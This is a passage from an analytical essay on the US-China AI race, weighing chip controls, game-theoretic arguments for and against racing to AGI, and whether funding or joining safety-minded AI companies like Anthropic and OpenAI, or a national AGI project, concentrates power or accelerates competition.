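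Transformer also finds no sign that the Chinese government is gathering the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Against racing to AGI* adds that researchers still move between the US and China and that developers still release many leading models for anyone to download. A racing government would probably stop both.

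Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A developer that is behind may give its models away to win users. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of chip controls quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, as saying that the problem had never been money but the bans on chip shipments. If so, the controls have made China's intentions harder to judge, because low spending could mean either that China doesn't want to race or that it can't get enough chips to do so.

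Chinese developers are more ambitious than the government's official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will need a body to act in the physical world. Chinese companies also work hard to keep up with American ones. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. This is aggressive competition, but a company can copy a rival to win customers whether or not its government plans to reach superintelligence first.

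As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also point to an NBC News report from a year earlier that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret programme remains possible, and official plans would reveal little about it. But people who claim that China is already racing should be able to cite evidence beyond its wish to lead in AI, which nearly every large country shares.

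### How China responded to the chip controls

China's efforts to make its own AI chips are the most likely example of a reaction to American policy. In May 2025, a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as comparable to top American chips and as a Chinese-made alternative for countries that can't buy them. That August, another UTS commentary (2025) reported that China had summoned Nvidia over a suspected capability in its chips, which the company denied. The commentary predicted that China would ban such chips from government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency.

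By November 2026 China was buying few American AI chips even when it could. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said there was a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

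Bessent has an interest in showing that the controls work, and his remark doesn't establish why the orders are low. Chinese companies may have had less need to order American chips because they could use them in other ways, such as renting them abroad. Four days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department announced a crackdown on smuggling and on data centres outside China, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rules restrict remote access to advanced American chips.

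China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, eight years earlier. The controls probably made that goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

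A country that can lose its chip supply overnight has good reason to make chips at home, even if it only wants AI for factories and hospitals. So China's chip programme is evidence that it responded to American action, but not that it responded by racing to AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the risk of a snowball effect in which harsher American measures corner China, which then looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

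The controls may make China less able to race but more willing to, so their supporters and critics can both be partly right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China will be able to race in 2030 and, independently, a 40% chance that it will want to. The chance of a race is then 12%. If the controls halve the first figure to 15% but raise the second to 60%, the chance of a race falls to 9%. If they reduce the first figure only to 25% and still raise the second to 60%, the chance of a race rises to 15%. An official who wants to know whether the controls make a race less likely therefore has to estimate both effects.

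### Comparing the three explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China was racing already | The 2017 plan and early chip subsidies | Official plans treat AI mainly as a tool for industry |
| American action caused the race | A harder push for Chinese chips after 2022 | China wanted its own chips earlier, and a state race to AGI is hard to find |
| Commerce drove both sides | Lobbying by American companies, copying by Chinese ones | Chip controls cost American companies sales |

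Different explanations fit different parts of the competition. American action probably sped up a chip effort that China had already begun. Commerce can explain most of the competition between developers, since DeepSeek would want to match OpenAI's models even if neither government cared about AGI. It can't explain the chip controls, which Nvidia opposed and which kept the company from selling some of its best products.

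There is too little sign that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence to say that American policy has caused a race. But that also means American policy could still cause one. Transformer reports that when the Action Plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't establish that Chinese policy changed, but it does suggest that American talk of a race can weaken the people in China most likely to oppose one.

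### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then lowers two of these numbers. The table shows the resulting payoffs to the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
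|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

The payoff from both countries racing falls because racing makes disasters more likely. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it. The payoff from racing alone falls because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might need AI fifteen generations ahead of its rival's, for instance, and the rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the country's models or sabotaging its data centres.

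The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because on these payoffs the United States does better by racing if China races, and no worse if China doesn't. The argument against racing therefore depends on the paper's further claim that China is more likely to race if the United States does. Treating China's choice as fixed repeats the mistake Jeffrey found in the argument for disarmament, except that here it favours the arms race.

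Suppose the chance that China races is a if the United States races and b if the United States holds back. For the United States, racing is worth 3 − 2a on average, and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so holding back is better if b is less than two-thirds of a. An official might think there is a 30% chance that China will race whatever happens, a 30% chance that it will race only if the United States does, a 5% chance that it will race only if the United States holds back, and a 35% chance that it won't race in either case. Then a is 60% and b is 35%, so holding back is worth 1.95 and racing 1.8. If the official moves ten percentage points from "only if the United States does" to "whatever happens", a stays the same but b rises to 45%. Holding back is then worth 1.65, which is less than the 1.8 from racing.

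Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of their payoffs rather than the exact numbers. They also leave open what to do about a rival who is certain to race. If two hasty projects would probably end in human extinction, a race may be worse for the US than being dominated by China, and the US would then do better to hold back whatever China did.

Rendall and colleagues add the danger of war. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, or put AI in charge of nuclear weapons to compensate for falling behind. They doubt that either nuclear power would attack the other over something that still sounds like science fiction, but think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

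Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race because AI has no finish line. They also argue that a leader helps its rivals by showing them what works. OpenAI released o1, its first model to use long chains of reasoning, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If followers depend this much on the leader, American restraint would also slow China, because there would be less to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They also accept that a self-improving AI might give its owner a lasting lead if each improvement made the next one easier, but they expect diminishing returns.

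### The case for racing

The most unusual argument for speed is that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that countries start wars by mistake when they don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer countries spend in the years just before AGI, the more chances they have to make such a mistake. Once AGI exists, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

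This is an argument for moving fast in the open. Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through test results and computing power use, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. Her best reply is that openness can come in small steps, because countries can check each other's chips and electricity use without seeing how the AI works, and even rivals want to avoid an unintended war.

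Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, gives evidence in the same volume that competition already makes developers less careful. Companies sometimes used to hold a new model back for many months, but outside testers now get a few days or weeks with one. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some, but not all, of this acceleration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

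The disagreement depends partly on timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster would shorten that period only slightly, and there is less time to make the result safe.

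Most supporters of racing argue more simply that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might rule the world permanently. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he favours an alliance of democracies to stay ahead of China. Racing might be worth a considerable risk to prevent permanent dictatorship. Restraint would be a poor defence if China secretly broke its promises, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

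A lead could also give a country time to make its AI systems safe. Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead this way, whereas a country barely ahead would risk being overtaken if it paused. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States. The best counterargument for seeking a lead is that a later president might choose differently, but only if the country is still ahead.

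Another argument is that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing AI down also slows their work. This is a good reason to keep developing AI until it is capable enough to reveal the important problems, but a weaker reason to hurry past each new level of capability, because researchers then have less time to learn from it.

The two sides disagree less about the value of a lead than about the value of speed. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having and support investment in chips and power generation, but they object to abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis to get it. The United States could protect its lead by guarding its models against theft, which would also make it harder for a reckless rival to get them. Removing safety rules might also extend the lead, but it would make American systems more dangerous.

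Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence if China races while the United States holds back. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. They doubt this could work for long, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and a sabotage campaign could turn into a war. They prefer cooperation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could begin by sharing what it learns about safety, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

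### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China held a series of talks in autumn 2026 that tested how much cooperation was still possible. After the first round in September, Chinese state media called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited the White House, where he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

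Even so, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

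Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. The next day Bessent announced the leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work.

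The meetings are evidence that rivals can still cooperate on some things. They went ahead despite the new chip controls, so such controls don't automatically end talks, although China might have offered more without them. But nothing the two governments announced limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel and a promise to keep humans in charge of major attacks are useful even to countries that are racing as fast as they can.

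Xi's appeals for safeguards are also ambiguous, because if China is years behind in chips, it has a selfish reason to want limits that would mostly hold back the United States. Trump's resistance is easier to interpret, because he told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. On this evidence, the United States talks about a race more than China does and is less willing to discuss slowing down.

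A better test would be to offer China a limit that requires both countries to give something up and that each can check the other is keeping, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single system. If China refused a fair offer, the case for racing would be stronger, but if it accepted and allowed inspections, the United States would have much less reason to race. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

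## Backing a few AI companies for the sake of safety

Several of the leading AI companies exist partly because people who feared AI built it themselves or funded others to build it. They were betting that a handful of companies would decide how AI turns out. On that assumption, someone who wants it to turn out well should fund, found or work inside one of those companies, because work done elsewhere may never influence the people who decide.

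This is leverage weighting, so people can act on the few-actor scenario without thinking it is likely. Like buying shares in a leading company, backing a few companies looks best on short timelines. But Forethought estimates that the future is worth less if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if it does by 2035, mainly because of extreme concentration of power. Backing a few companies therefore appeals most in a scenario where adding to their power is especially dangerous.

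### How the bet can bring the scenario about

A company with a reputation for caution can hire people who would refuse to work for its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh writes that confidence in the altruism of Anthropic's staff and leaders was a large part of the reason for joining. The same reputation can also attract money, because a grant or investment from a respected safety funder reassures other backers.

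The reputation also helps with governments, because officials who want advice on AI safety are more likely to call a company they already trust than a startup they have never heard of. Transformer describes the Biden administration's approach to chip controls as reflecting Anthropic's worldview. Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. This doesn't prove that Anthropic shaped the policy, since officials may have reached the same view on their own.

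Rules may then suit the companies that helped to write them. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh welcomes this as an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on a pace of development, but adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to work in its favour. If three companies negotiate a limit, it will probably suit all three better than it suits a fourth that took no part.

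Universities, regulators and independent evaluators can lose the people they need to check the companies. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, held a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before working at DeepMind, OpenAI and then Anthropic. Moving to a company makes sense for a researcher, because the most capable models are there. But if enough researchers move, the public has to rely more on what the companies report about themselves.

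### When a new company adds a competitor

Founding a company can instead make power less concentrated. If two companies lead and a safety-minded group starts a third, neither of the first two can dominate as easily, but each company then has two rivals to worry about.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with no information about capability, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.75, the chance of disaster is 1/3 with two teams and 5/9 with three. Adding the third team would keep the chance at 1/3 only if it lowered everyone's enmity to 0.5. A founder who leaves a company because they don't trust its leaders seems more likely to raise enmity than to lower it.

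Backing another company may still be worthwhile even if it intensifies the race. As a made-up example, suppose that with two companies the chance of AI takeover is 20%, and that if no takeover happens, there is a 15% chance that one company seizes control of society. If a future with a takeover is worth 0, a future under that company 10, and any other future 60, the expected value is 0.8 × (0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 10) = 42. A third company lowers the 15% to 10% but raises the chance of takeover to 22%, which makes the expected value 0.78 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10) = 42.9, a small gain. If the third company raised the chance of takeover by more than about 3.6 points, it would do harm overall.

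### Why the founders started their companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In a post on X, Hassabis describes building AGI as the vision behind the company and says he expects AI to be enormously beneficial if people build it safely and responsibly.

OpenAI was founded in response to that purchase. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on court documents, so it shows what Altman told a potential backer at the time, not how he later remembered it.

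Fortune (2023) reports that Musk saw OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit that would counterbalance Google's power in AI. He and Hassabis competed to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Musk considered winning him pivotal to OpenAI's success. Sutskever's move from one leading group to another spread scarce talent between two companies and gave Google a capable rival.

According to Transformer, Anthropic was also founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Sutskever then left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a company devoted to building superintelligence safely. So three times in fourteen years, people who distrusted the existing developers started another one, which added a competitor without persuading the old ones to stop.

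People who warned about AI also helped start this sequence. On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (Smoking Robot, 2023). He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but he was also teasing a prominent critic, and his 2015 email gives Google as the reason. His claim about DeepMind has better support. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the company's founders to their first funder. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) identifies that funder as Peter Thiel and adds that Yudkowsky once wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's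 influence may therefore have come partly from his early enthusiasm. Either way, investors and founders got the idea from him that superhuman AI was possible and important, and several of them decided to build it.

These early founders were probably harder to replace than anyone who starts an AI company today. Altman recalls that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). Founders tend to overstate how alone they were, but if his account is even partly accurate, few others were ready to start one. That fits badly with the argument in his email. Google might well have built AGI anyway, but a second well-funded project was much less certain.

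### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment.

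OpenAI's grant was far larger than those to outside safety groups. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute. A 2017 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, came to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy justified the difference partly by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its own work on AI would matter more than usual, and OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

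Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a clear case of leverage weighting. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading group, and whether the two organisations still agreed about risk. A renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk, which could cover almost anything. As is usual with leverage weighting, none of the listed questions was directly about whether the grant would make AI arrive sooner or make OpenAI more dominant.

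Open Philanthropy also relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its plan. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. Still, OpenAI's own researchers were poorly placed to judge whether a funder should make OpenAI stronger.

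Hoffman was among those who objected at the time, arguing in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI drew money and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on superintelligence. Hoffman also expected the grant to make long-term fundraising harder for these groups. MIRI had received only $500,000 from Open Philanthropy the year before, which is evidence against an immediate effect of this kind. Open Philanthropy also had strong reservations about MIRI's research, so MIRI might not have received much more even without OpenAI.

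Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Open Philanthropy gives away, later reviewed messages from the period and discussed them with Karnofsky. He sees essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company before 2019, or received more from other donors. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he is right that OpenAI already existed and had wealthy backers.

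A critic answered that research is a gamble and that extra money buys more attempts. In the critic's example, each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would give it about a 26% chance of success (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it already had $200 million, the grant would raise its chance only from about 87% to 90%. OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, and if it could draw on all of that, the grant would make almost no difference. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the promised money OpenAI could count on in 2017.

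The effect of the board seat is also uncertain. Moskovitz credits Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that it is hard to establish what difference a director makes. Karnofsky later left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. He endorsed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement. She was among the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned days later. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make the decision last once OpenAI's staff and investors turned against it. Influence bought this way may therefore fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

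### How far Anthropic sped up its rivals

The only numerical estimate with any reasoning behind it comes from an online exchange in 2023. A critic of the idea of a "careful AI lab" guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The critic argued that Google wasn't yet a serious competitor in released products, so OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic hadn't existed.

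A supporter of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by three months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. Politicians would also have noticed AI later. The critic thought the effect would compound, because an early release attracts money and talent that speed up all later work. The supporter saw no reason for the effect to exceed three months, since some release would eventually have attracted the money.

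The supporter had shared the critic's worry in mid-2022, but thought another careful company would add much less to the race after ChatGPT's release. On this view, a company's effect on the race depends heavily on when it enters, and the first public demonstration of a technology does the most to start a race.

The evidence is thin, but the size of the effect matters a lot. On the earlier assumption that the chance of fully automated AI research rises by 15 percentage points a year, a speed-up of three to five months adds about 4 to 6 points. If only a tenth of the speed-up carries over from products to the automation of research, it adds about half a point. In the earlier example based on Taylor's values, offsetting a five-point shift took a 5.1-point cut in takeover risk, while offsetting a half-point shift takes a cut of only about 0.6 points. Someone could believe that Anthropic's safety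 work cuts takeover risk by at least 0.6 points but by much less than 5.1.

Zarkesh, who left Anthropic about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026, believes the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race". Zarkesh says this happened in three ways: Anthropic advanced the frontier itself, Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's answers, and OpenAI and Google came under more pressure to focus on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh doesn't quantify any of these effects. As a former research manager, Zarkesh has good evidence about what Anthropic did but less about what OpenAI or Google would have done without it, although Zarkesh has since had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists.

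The letter is more persuasive about how the company changed. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on AI capabilities at all. It later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and then came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each step follows easily from the original bet that the world is safer with a careful company in front, because almost anything that keeps the company in front can then look like a safety measure.

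Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has a motive to distrust its competitors, because the more responsible they seem, the harder it is to justify racing against them. This would make the bet partly self-fulfilling even if it had no effect on the speed of research. A company that expects rivals to behave badly is slow to make agreements with them, and the rivals then have less reason to hold back.

### What the companies say for themselves

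Altman's claim that AI would happen anyway remains the simplest defence. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a version of it in November 2023, days after Altman's return. Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but far better than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success, but he had strongly opposed commercialising AI in 2019 because he worried about what the incentives would do to the company.

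The comparison with "the next most likely outcomes" is the right one, but it is very hard to check. Some people who expected AGI to come from finance or an ordinary technology company consider today's leaders a lucky result. That view covers who leads but not how fast they move. The most careful of five companies can still make the world more dangerous if the other four would have moved more slowly without it.

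Access to frontier models is a more concrete benefit. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that leading companies would be essential to effective technical safety work, especially if industry came to matter more than universities, and that their involvement would make such work respectable. Industry did come to matter more. In Zarkesh's judgment, Anthropic has published valuable alignment research, and some of it would have been hard to do without access to a leading model.

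The companies also hope to influence norms and law. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency and working with politicians on regulation. More recently, the company has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These steps required sacrifices, and a company with no leading model couldn't have taken them.

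But setting an example works only if rivals follow it. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation. A company known for caution can also set a bad example. If it drops a promise to pause, its competitors can cite that decision to justify relaxing their own rules.

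### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, appealed to safety-minded staff on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it alone will use such AI morally.

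Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay at AI companies, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he recalls how motivated reasoning kept him from seeing that his own research could do harm, and suspects that it affects these employees too. His alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

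His letter followed a series of departures. Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, saying publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew further with calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit soon afterwards and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

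The obvious reply to Bengio is that the people who leave would be those most likely to refuse to help with an unsafe launch. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom would refuse to help with a launch they thought unsafe. If half of those 300 resign and only a tenth of their replacements would refuse, the number falls to 165. Many safety researchers already reason this way. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes them as feeling trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

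Bengio's point about motivated reasoning is the best answer to this. If staying gradually persuades half of the 300 that the next launch is fine, only 150 would still refuse, and the outcome for the company is much the same. Zarkesh reports recognising the full extent of such reasoning only after leaving. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Those people at least had not talked themselves out of worrying, and a public warning is harder for a company to dismiss when it comes from a current employee rather than a former one.

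A person's role at the company also matters. Coxon's resignation took a researcher away from making models more capable, while a resignation from a safety team mainly takes away safety work. Bengio addresses both groups in the same terms, but his case is much stronger for capabilities researchers. For safety researchers, it depends on whether the company uses their work to reduce risk or to speed up its next release.

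Critics doubt that LawZero's technical approach is as sound as Bengio hopes, and they worry that it will arrive too late because leading models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. The $200 million is less than OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in a day at their July rate. Bengio plans to raise billions more, but LawZero would then start to resemble the earlier companies, whose founders also thought they could build AI more safely than anyone else. LawZero answers to no shareholders, an important difference from Anthropic, but OpenAI also began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company within four years.

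Benton chose a third course and left Anthropic for the independent evaluator METR. Benton argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that political support for restraint is unlikely while outsiders can't see what the companies have. Working for an evaluator returns some expertise to outside institutions without adding another developer. If governments forced companies to disclose more, the case for staying would weaken, because people outside could do more of the work that now requires a job inside.

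### Data that could separate the effects

People disagree so much about backing a few AI companies for the sake of safety partly because few people have looked at data that would show whether doing so concentrates power or intensifies the AI race.

| Data | Sign of concentration | Sign of a sharper race |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares | Smaller developers lose customers to the leaders | The leaders take customers from each other |
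| Computing shares | The leaders hold a growing share of AI chips | Rivals order more chips after a new company raises money |
| Staff movements | Recruits come from universities, regulators and nonprofits | Recruits come from other leading companies |
| Release timing | The gap between the leaders and the rest widens | Companies bring releases forward to answer each other |

A single new company can give the leading developers a strong rival and also make the market more concentrated. Suppose one developer has 40% of the market, another has 30%, and ten small ones have 3% each. A new safety-minded company then takes all the small developers' customers. The two leaders now face a strong new rival, but the number of developers has fallen from twelve to three. The sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, rises from about 0.26 to 0.34.

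Staff movements should be counted, because individual cases point in different directions. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2024 and left the next year for another new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Karnofsky came to Anthropic from philanthropy, and Benton left Anthropic for an evaluator. One way to do the count is to follow everyone who published on AI safety in 2016 and record where they worked each year. Data on where Anthropic's early staff came from would help show whether its founding mainly divided talent already at OpenAI and Google or also drew many people into the leading companies from outside institutions.

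Release dates are the most useful evidence about Anthropic's effect on rivals, but public dates aren't enough. OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT in November 2022 because it feared a competitor or because the product was ready. Planning documents from before and after OpenAI learned of Anthropic's progress would show whether it moved the launch date.

Anthropic's delay of its next large training run is another test of whether pressure from Anthropic was making its rivals hurry. If it was, they should now postpone some of their own training runs or releases; otherwise, their schedules should stay the same. The heads of several companies were also calling for a slowdown that autumn, so a postponement could have other causes. If rivals kept to their original dates, that would be clearer evidence that Anthropic had not been speeding them up, because they would have had two reasons to slow down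 and acted on neither.

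## Backing a single national or allied AI project

Someone who expects a few actors to control the most capable AI can ask governments to choose those actors, rather than back an existing company. Two American plans from 2024 would do this through a national programme or an alliance of democracies. Other proposals would have an international body develop AGI. Each plan suits a particular scenario and would help bring it about.

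### Three proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its ten key recommendations. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill orders for them before others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover.

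The commission's plan assumes that countries are racing to build AGI and that the first to reach it wins. Adopting the plan would make such a race more likely, because the United States would be announcing that it is racing and paying American companies to go faster. It would also favour a few companies, because developers without a contract would have to wait for scarce chips. The commission's introduction gives little evidence that China is racing to AGI. It lists AI with aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries China wants to dominate.

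Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Its opponents would eventually find it better to give up competing. Tegmark (2024) quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* before attacking it.

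Amodei's plan assumes that one bloc can turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Scaling quickly would shorten AI timelines, and the stated goal gives China a reason to speed up while it still has options. Tegmark thinks the plan "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and calls the result a suicide race because developers will probably build AGI before they can control it. That prediction looks too strong. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still found no obvious Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first, although the United States had already restricted China's access to chips. But the United States has adopted only parts of the plan, so China hasn't had to respond to all of it.

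In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and self-fulfilling. The belief that China will never accept limits could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

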